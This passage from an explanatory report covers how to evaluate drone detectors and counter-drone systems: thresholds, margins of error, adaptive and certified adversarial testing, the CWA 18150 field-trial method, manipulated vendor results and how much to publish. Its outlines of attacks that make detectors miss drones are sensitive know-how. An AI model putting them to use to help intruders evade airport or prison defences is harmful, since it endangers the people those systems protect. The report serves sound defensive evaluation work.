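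A tester can improve a detector's recall in fog by lowering its confidence threshold. Suppose recall in fog is 40% at a threshold of 0.5 and 60% at 0.2, but the lower threshold causes ten times as many false alarms in clear air. A report that uses 0.5 for clear images and 0.2 for foggy ones misrepresents the product's performance, unless the product also adjusts its threshold to the weather. The tester should choose the threshold on separate clean footage and keep it for every condition.

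Using the same threshold for two detectors can also be unfair, because a confidence of 0.5 may mean different things in each. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, sets each detector's threshold to the level at which it finds a fixed share of objects in clean images, such as 80%. It reports recall under attack and the rate of false alerts. For an airport, it would make more sense to match detectors by false alarms per hour and compare their recall.

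A detector can easily get the best possible score if false alarms aren't counted. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) defines a certified alarm as one that flags every successful attack within a budget, and points out that an alarm that always sounds meets this definition, even though its false-positive rate is 100%. Likewise, a drone detector that drew boxes over the whole sky could have perfect recall however thick the fog.

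Scores also depend on how false alarms are measured. Levy Birkental and colleagues report the false-discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. For the clear-trained detector, it rises steadily from 3% in clear air to 92% in the heaviest fog. The number of false alarms, however, rises and then falls. The published precision and recall imply about 27 for every 1,000 drones in clear air, roughly 400 at β = 0.09, and only about 110 in the heaviest fog, where the detector hardly reports anything. The rate keeps rising because correct detections disappear faster than false ones.

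### Seeds, videos and margins of error

A detector trained from a single random seed may score well by luck, and a developer who tries five seeds and publishes only the best run will usually overstate the detector's performance. In the fog benchmark, the standard deviation between three seeds was 0.002 in clear air but 0.020 at β = 0.06, where the score was falling fastest. The benchmark's text gives a maximum of 0.006 for this detector, but the published results contradict this. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval at β = 0.06 is about 0.23 to 0.33 around the mean score of 0.278. A single run is therefore least reliable where the score falls fastest, which is the part of the curve most useful to a buyer.

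The choice of videos adds uncertainty to the score. The fog benchmark's 91 test videos would contain about 80,000 labelled drones if they were of average length. If every frame were independent, a recall of 0.382 would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the detector found either all or none of the drones in each video, there would be only 91 independent results, and the margin would be about 10 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so a tester who treats frames as independent will understate it.

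Scores on smaller datasets are less precise. The validation set of AVID, the paired bird and drone footage from Raghavan and colleagues, has 3,250 frame pairs but only 13 videos. If a system tracked the target in about half of the videos, the margin of error on that share would be around 27 points.

Testers can estimate the margin of error in a practical way by drawing whole videos at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recalculating the score. The spread of scores over a thousand samples shows how much the result depends on which videos happened to be in the test. To compare two detectors, or the same detector in clear air and fog, the tester should use the same videos for both in each sample and calculate the difference. Even a perfect result is uncertain, because a system that misses no drone in 30 independent runs could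 still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

### Attackers who know the defence

A weak attack makes any detector look robust, as the attack on DETR did once someone had resized the images.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, took more care over this. They tested their detector with full-access attacks that aimed separately at its labels and its boxes, and others that made objects vanish, changed their labels or created false ones. They ran each attack for 40 to 100 steps so that it would use its full budget against every model.

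Defences need a further test, because an attacker who knows about a defence can design the attack around it. Suppose a program removes suspicious patches from an image before it reaches the detector. An attack optimised against the detector alone may fail only because it wasn't optimised to get past the program. The tester should therefore optimise the attack against the program and the detector together, which is called an adaptive attack.

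*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines thirteen published defences. For each one, its authors read the description, hypothesised why the defence might fail, designed an attack based on that hypothesis, and revised the attack when it didn't work. They argue that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

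When Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on patch defences, several did much worse, and attackers could easily bypass one called SAC. PAD held up relatively well. The researchers attribute this to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes the attack hard to optimise. That protection is weaker than the result suggests, because a better search method might overcome it.

*AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars, offers a useful model for reporting such tests. It uses a second network to generate new versions of the detector while the system is running, so the attacker doesn't know exactly which version to fool. The tests cover four levels of knowledge:

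1. The attacker has only the original detector.
2. The attacker also has versions that the system used in the past.
3. The attacker also has the generator, and can make more versions.
4. The attacker has every component.

In the adaptive tests that used the generator, the attack success rate rose only moderately. But the attack became weaker when it had to fool more generated versions at once, which the paper attributes to harder optimisation. An attacker can always ignore the extra versions, so the result to report is the most damaging attack at each level of attacker knowledge, however many versions it used.

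### What a certificate adds

Even a good adaptive test shows only that one team failed to find a stronger attack. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can push the score below a certain value. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that the proof also covers adaptive attacks nobody has invented yet.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, produced the first such bound for a whole object detector. Their program makes 2,000 copies of each image, adds random noise to each one, partly removes it again, and runs the detector on all of them. It then takes the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image shifts the results only slightly, so the median can't move far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has an L2 norm below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

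Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The program then tries every combination of those limits for the corners of the box. If even the worst combination overlaps the true box by more than half, and the label can't change, the detection counts as certified. Certified recall is the number of certified detections divided by the number of real objects.

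This treatment lowered YOLOv3's average precision on everyday photographs from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the certified figure was 4.2%. An attack on the treated detector cut its recall by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certified figure is probably far below the true robustness. However, the attack estimated its direction from just five noisy copies of an image at a time, so a stronger one might have done more damage. The true robustness lies somewhere between the certified figure and the attack result.

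The budget is also small compared with the change needed to erase a drone. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.36 corresponds to 92 grey levels, less than a tenth of the 1,000 needed to erase a clearly visible ten-pixel drone.

Certificates against patches depend heavily on where the patch may go. Assuming a detector that is perfect on clean images, *DetectorGuard* could certify 28.6% of objects in one test if the patch stayed far from the object, but only 8.3% if it could cover part of it. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), which counts an object as protected if the detector is guaranteed to find even a tiny part of it, notes that a patch can cover a small object entirely. If a patch covered a ten-pixel drone this way, no certificate could protect it.

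Zheng and colleagues found that these two defences also did worse than the best uncertified ones against an actual attack. With YOLOv3 and a single patch, they scored 68.5% and 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. A buyer has to weigh the guarantee that comes with these two defences against their lower measured scores.

Such comparisons can mislead if the two figures have different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that its measured robustness counts only cases the model got right before the attack, while its certified accuracy counts all cases. In the example of 1,000 drones, the detector withstands the attack on 50% of the drones it originally found, which is 45% of all drones. Only the 45% figure is comparable with certified recall.

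A certificate can also give false reassurance once a detector is deployed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it guarantees only that the answer won't change within the budget, and the answer may be wrong. A classifier that labels everything "bird" would get a certificate for every image. Benchmark testers can exclude certified answers that are wrong because they know the correct ones, but nobody at an airport has that information. A certificate also can't show whether someone has already altered the image, and it doesn't cover changes outside its threat model, such as rotating the object.

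Robustness proofs for full-size drone detectors are still some way off. Lébé and colleagues limit how much a change in the image can alter their detector's features, but they give no certificate because matching boxes and removing duplicates make one hard to derive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a much smaller version of YOLO that takes 52 × 52 pixel images. The detector in the fog benchmark takes images with about 150 times as many pixels.

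### A reporting checklist

The checklist below builds on Raghavan and colleagues' reporting advice for AVID-C and on Carlini and colleagues' evaluation checklist. Carlini and colleagues warn that following such a list blindly can do more harm than good. They also mention that one team spent five times longer rebuilding other people's defences than testing them, which is a strong argument for the last item.

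| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Task | Sensor, classes, and whether the test scores detection, classification or tracking |
| Data | Number of videos or recordings as well as frames; how the tester separated training from test data; results on a dataset from elsewhere |
| Target size | Scores by size in pixels, with the number of drones in each group |
| Degradation | Type, strength and affected sensor; the contrast or signal-to-noise ratio that remains at the target |
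| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, with the budget relative to the target's contrast |
| Threshold | The value used, how the tester chose it, and whether it stayed the same in every condition |
| Scores | Clean score, score under test, and both losses; the denominator of any success rate |
| Curves | Results at every severity or budget, with the worst case beside the average |
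| False alarms | Number per hour in every condition, including long recordings without drones |
| Tracks | The rule for starting a track, and the share of drones tracked in whole videos |
| Uncertainty | Number of training seeds and the spread between them; a margin of error based on whole videos |
| Attack strength | Attacks tried, number of steps, and a random change of the same size as a control |
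| Defence | Results against an attacker who knows how it works; its cost in clean accuracy and processing time |
| Certificate | The exact changes it covers, and certified recall as a share of all drones |
| Materials | Code, model weights and settings that let another team repeat the test, with controlled access where publication could help an attacker |

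## Tests of complete counter-drone systems

A counter-drone system can miss drones even if its detector passes every robustness test. The radar also has to point the camera at the right part of the sky, the software has to join detections into tracks, and an operator has to notice the alarm and believe it. Field trials test these steps together by flying real drones near an installed system.

### Why a model's score is not a system's score

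Even a detector with perfect recall on test images will miss a drone if the system's pointing error leaves the drone outside the camera's picture. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European Committee for Standardization, includes a review of 144 counter-drone products. Only eight manufacturers stated how accurately their product measures a drone's direction while tracking it, and the least accurate figure was 5 degrees, an error of about 87 metres at 1 kilometre. If such a system points a camera with a 4-degree field of view, the picture covers only 2 degrees on either side of its centre, so the drone may well be outside it.

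A system can also do better than its detector, since a tracker can use a later, clearer frame and a second sensor may detect a drone that the first one missed. Poor performance by the operator can cancel this advantage. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) examines which features of the screen and controls most affect operators' performance.

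De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, note that trials at one site are expensive and their results don't transfer easily to another. Reports of everyday incidents are little help, because only 5% of those they analysed mention a working detection system. Buyers are left with manufacturers' claims, often that a product detects 90 or 95% of drones. De Cubber told Savage (2023), a reporter for the defence publisher Janes, that such claims are "worthless" without a standard test.

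### From a scenario to a test flight

De Cubber managed COURAGEOUS, the EU-funded project that set out to create such a test. CEN published the result in October 2024 as CWA 18150, a CEN Workshop Agreement, which interested parties can produce faster than a full standard. Seventeen organisations, including police forces, INTERPOL and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, approved the document, which CEN states is not an official standard. It covers complete systems for detecting, tracking and identifying drones, but not individual sensors or ways of stopping a drone.

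The method starts from ten scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, a concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border. In the airport scenario, a careless pilot flies a single fixed-wing drone with a camera on a rainy evening, with planes, helicopters and some birds in the area. Users can add their own scenarios.

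The project then listed 92 general user needs, each marked "shall", "should" or "may" in order of priority, and further needs for each scenario. For example, a system shall follow several drones at once and shall alert the operator if a sensor disconnects. The project derived about 80 functional requirements from these needs and chose the relevant ones for each scenario. Regular performance checks are only a "may", which seems too low a priority for products that receive software updates.

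Next, the testers write a script that sets the type of drone, its route, height and speed. Each drone carries a satellite-positioning logger, whose record is taken as the drone's true position. All the clocks must agree, because for a drone flying at 20 metres per second, a one-second clock error would be counted as a 20-metre error by the system. The testers also log wind, rain, visibility, radio signals and background noise. A falconer brings live birds, and some runs have no intruding drone, so that the testers can check for false alarms.

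Ideally, testers run every system on the same flights at the same time. This works for cameras and radio receivers, but radars transmit and can disturb one another, so testers run them in turn. Two radars may therefore encounter different weather and different wild birds. The logs can help explain a resulting difference in scores but can't remove it. Testers don't log where the birds are, so they may be unable to tell whether a false track followed a gull or nothing at all. They also can't choose the weather, and a trial in a sunny week provides no evidence about fog. This is one reason simulated fog remains useful despite its faults.

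The manufacturer's team installs the equipment in a position chosen to maximize its performance. Results may be worse after airport staff have run the system for a year.

### Turning tracks into scores

To illustrate the measures, suppose a test lasts ten minutes and a drone is in the monitored area for 100 seconds. The system starts a track after 10 seconds, loses the drone behind a building at 50 seconds, and finds it again at 60 seconds but gives it a new track number. After the drone leaves, a false track lasts for 20 seconds. The system raises an alarm for as long as any track exists.

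| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking immediateness | Delay between the drone's arrival and its first track | 10 seconds |
| Track completeness | Share of the drone's time in the area with at least one track on it | 80% |
| Track continuity | Number of separate tracks for the one drone | 2 |
| Longest track segment | Largest share of the time under a single track | 40% |
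| Missed alarm rate | Share of the drone's time without an alarm | 20% |
| F1 score | Precision and recall combined, counted in seconds | 0.80 |

Other measures cover errors in position and speed, duplicate tracks on one drone, and tracks on nothing.

CEN defines the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, which here is 20 of the 100 seconds of alarms, or 20%. De Cubber and colleagues describe it in the same words, but their formula divides the false alarms by all the time without a drone, which gives 20 of 500 seconds, or 4%. An operator would probably prefer the number of false tracks per hour, which is six here, based on one in ten minutes.

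The document also uses the word "identification" in two senses. In its list of definitions, the word means describing an object in detail, such as by naming the model of drone. In the chapter on scoring, it means classifying objects as malicious drones, and the measures count right and wrong alarms. A system with a high identification score may therefore be unable to name the drone's model.

Detection range is scored as the fraction of the drone's approach that remains when the system first detects it. If a drone flies from 3 kilometres away to 1 kilometre and is first detected at 2.5, the score is (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.75. If it starts at 5 kilometres instead and is still detected at 2.5, the score falls to 0.38. The system performed equally well in both cases, so scores are comparable only between systems that faced the same flights.

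Testers then convert each result into a score from 0 to 1, based on what the user wants from the system, and combine the scores for detection, tracking and identification. They can weight the scores by the user's priorities, and the weights can decide which product ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for finding drones and 0.3 for avoiding false alarms, while system B scores 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, B comes out ahead by 0.65 to 0.60. If finding drones counts for 70%, A comes out ahead by 0.72 to 0.67. A prison and an airport might therefore sensibly choose different systems, but a combined score is of little use unless its parts and weights are shown.

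### Athens, Lombardsijde and the ATLAS centre

The project tested its method in three countries. The first trial, at Athens airport in March 2023, used the political rally scenario. The second took place at the Lombardsijde military base in Belgium from 2 to 5 October 2023, and the third at the ATLAS flight test centre in Spain. The second and third trials used other scenarios, such as land and maritime borders. The teams flew both commercial and home-built drones, mostly on programmed routes. Police units also flew blind missions with freer, more erratic movements.

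Each company supplied its system's output in a common file format. The project matched this output to the drones' logged positions, calculated the measures and gave each system a score.

De Cubber and colleagues conclude that the trials confirmed the method can distinguish between systems, but they published none of the scores. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the systems' scores differed, or whether the systems ranked in the same order at all three sites.

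The project also tested its method in simulation. De Cubber and colleagues describe simulated bad weather and electronic interference, but according to CEN, the project had no models of either and left them out. It also could not get models of real products, which are proprietary, so it built a simple generic one. The simulation can therefore help check the scoring procedure, but it provides no evidence about how well any product withstands fog or interference.

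### A different kind of adversary

CWA 18150 describes its field method as "Adversarial Testing", using "adversarial" in yet another sense. Here the adversary is a red team of pilots who try to get their drones past the defences.

The method covers some of the deceptions a sensor might face. Birds serve as look-alikes, the test site can include jamming equipment, and some tests may use spoofing devices that create "ghost" drones. The tests for artificial intelligence include trees, buildings, birds, groups of drones and drones with different loads. None of these tests uses inputs optimised to fool a detector, so a good score under CWA 18150 is not evidence of robustness to such inputs.

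Users ask for more than the tests cover. They want a system to detect drones regardless of shape and colour. Taken literally, this would include bird-shaped drones and altered surfaces, but no trial could test every shape. The alerts they ask for may also not be enough against spoofing, since a spoofed sensor is still connected and may be working normally.

Testers treat each system as a black box and score only its output, which lets them compare very different products without asking for trade secrets. But they often can't tell whether the radar, the camera's detector or the tracker caused a missed drone, and they can't run a full-access attack because they don't have the model's weights. Someone would have to test the machine-learning components separately, before the field trial. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, propose certifying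 AI systems through explicit measurements of this kind. They illustrate this by measuring the uncertainty of a drone detection system.

CWA 18150 also requires systems to comply with the European Union's AI Act once the Act applies, but it does not specify how a tester would check compliance.

### Other official tests

In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security spent a week assessing counter-drone products with police and other first responders at a federal test site. According to *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026), a department statement, the director of the laboratory in charge said the team was looking specifically at mitigation, meaning ways of stopping a drone. The assessment shouldn't count as evidence about detection, because a product that is good at stopping a known drone may still be poor at finding one. The statement gives no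 results, but the department's programme for testing first responders' equipment produces reports that give final results and explain the test methods.

Published methods for testing detection are easier to find than published results, and De Cubber and colleagues list several. In 2017, researchers working for the US National Nuclear Security Administration described test techniques, performance measures and the data analysis needed to assess a system, but their method never became a standard. INTERPOL published a report on a counter-drone exercise in 2022. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has written, in coordination with an American committee, performance requirements for detecting uncooperative drones around airports. NATO's annual exercise mainly tests whether different products work together.

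De Cubber and colleagues reported in 2025 that more methods were being developed. Germany's standards institute was preparing a drone-detection standard with tests of conformity, the UK's National Protective Security Authority was developing a test standard, and the International Organization for Standardization was drafting guidance for users and manufacturers. If these bodies define measures such as the false-alarm rate differently, buyers will still find it hard to compare scores from different tests.

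### How a weak system can pass

A standard test is less useful if manufacturers can shape the results. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) borrow the term "p-hacking" from statistics, where it means trying one analysis after another until the result looks significant. They apply it to tweaking performance measures so that a model's accuracy looks better than it is, and give two invented examples.

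In the first, a start-up wins a public contract because its radar software scored best in both urban and rural areas. The start-up had trained and validated the software only on fixed-wing drones and didn't say so. When attackers send a drone with rotors to a public event, the system misses it. Nobody meant to deceive, but Janssens and Middeldorp still count this as p-hacking because the data skewed the evaluation.

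The second case involves deliberate deception. An army wants a radar system with an accuracy of at least 85%. The manufacturer uses only data from clear, dry weather to develop and test its model, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure. After delivery, the army asks how the model was developed and tested, but the company refuses to say, citing trade secrets. In a hailstorm, the system triggers too early, the commander trusts it, and the base is destroyed.

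Janssens and Middeldorp propose preregistration. Before development, the manufacturer would record its research design, including where the data come from, what errors they may contain and how it will clean them. It would also record later updates. Governments would require this when they buy. Janssens and Middeldorp make the manufacturer responsible because a commander can't check a model in the middle of an attack and could wrongly be blamed for its errors.

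A fixed target does create an incentive to cheat, and a manufacturer can meet one even without false data if it repeats a test and reports only the best result. Suppose the target is 85% accuracy, a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, and each test uses 100 objects. The classifier has about a 13% chance of meeting the target by luck in one test, and about a 75% chance of meeting it at least once in ten. With 1,000 objects in each test, the chance stays far below 1% even over ten tests. Accuracy is also a poor choice of target because if 85% of the objects in the test are birds, a classifier that labels everything "bird" meets the target and misses every drone.

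Preregistration would expose the nine tests that the manufacturer left out, but it might not have prevented the two invented disasters. A start-up could openly register a plan to use only fixed-wing drones, and the buyer would still have to notice the problem. An employee could also falsify results under a registered plan. An independent test with drones and recordings that the manufacturer has never seen would more reliably reveal the problem with testing only fixed-wing drones, but it would reveal the falsified results only if it included bad weather. Buyers should probably demand both preregistration and an independent test, and require access to the research design in the contract.

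Two invented cases can't show how common the problem is. Scores have been inflated in real tests too, which can happen without bad intent. Leakage between training and test data inflated the scores for the radio recordings that Shulman re-examined. AirGuard's radar classifier rarely recognised a type of aircraft missing from its training data, much like the start-up's system in the first case.

### How much to publish

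Published results let buyers compare products, let outsiders find mistakes in the tests, and make the findings harder to distort. CEN notes that the problem evaluators report most often is pressure from interested parties to misrepresent results. It sets "full disclosure and impartial reporting" as the goal, and warns that results will be wrong or inconsistent if one party hides its data.

The same document tells testers to record who receives each report and how much of it they may see. De Cubber and colleagues explain that COURAGEOUS released no scores because performance data on tools that protect critical infrastructure are sensitive. De Cubber said the project was sharing its results with the "end-user community", according to C-UAS Hub's *Project COURAGEOUS publishes pre standard for counter UAS testing methodology*.

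The concern is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a named product loses drones would help an intruder at any site known to use it. Software companies often publish a flaw after repairing it, but this works less well for drone detectors. Retraining a detector can't fix some blind spots, such as one caused by a hill that blocks a radar's view. Designers should still assume that the opponent knows how their system works, but that doesn't mean testers should publish the blind spots of systems already guarding airports.

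Secrecy has costs as well. A small airport or a prison outside the circle of trusted users has nothing but sales claims to go on, and a manufacturer with a poor product has little reason to improve it. Fortunately, a buyer making a first comparison needs different information from an intruder planning a flight, so testers could divide it up:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Test method, number of flights, kinds of target, weather, and whether the test included manipulated input | Everyone |
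| Overall scores for each product, with false alarms per hour and margins of error | Everyone, unless a specific risk outweighs the benefit |
| The conditions in which a named product fails | Its manufacturer, regulators and serious buyers, in confidence |
| Gaps in coverage at a particular site, and the details of successful attacks | Those who run or repair the system, and its testers |

The third row is the hardest to apply because someone has to decide who counts as a serious buyer. A public body could decide this and require the manufacturer to fix what it can by a set date.

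COURAGEOUS could also release its scores without the products' names, so that outsiders could check whether the method ranks systems consistently across the three sites. The project would have to leave out the sensor types too, because the press has already named some of the products at the Belgian trial and readers might use the sensor types to match those products to their scores.
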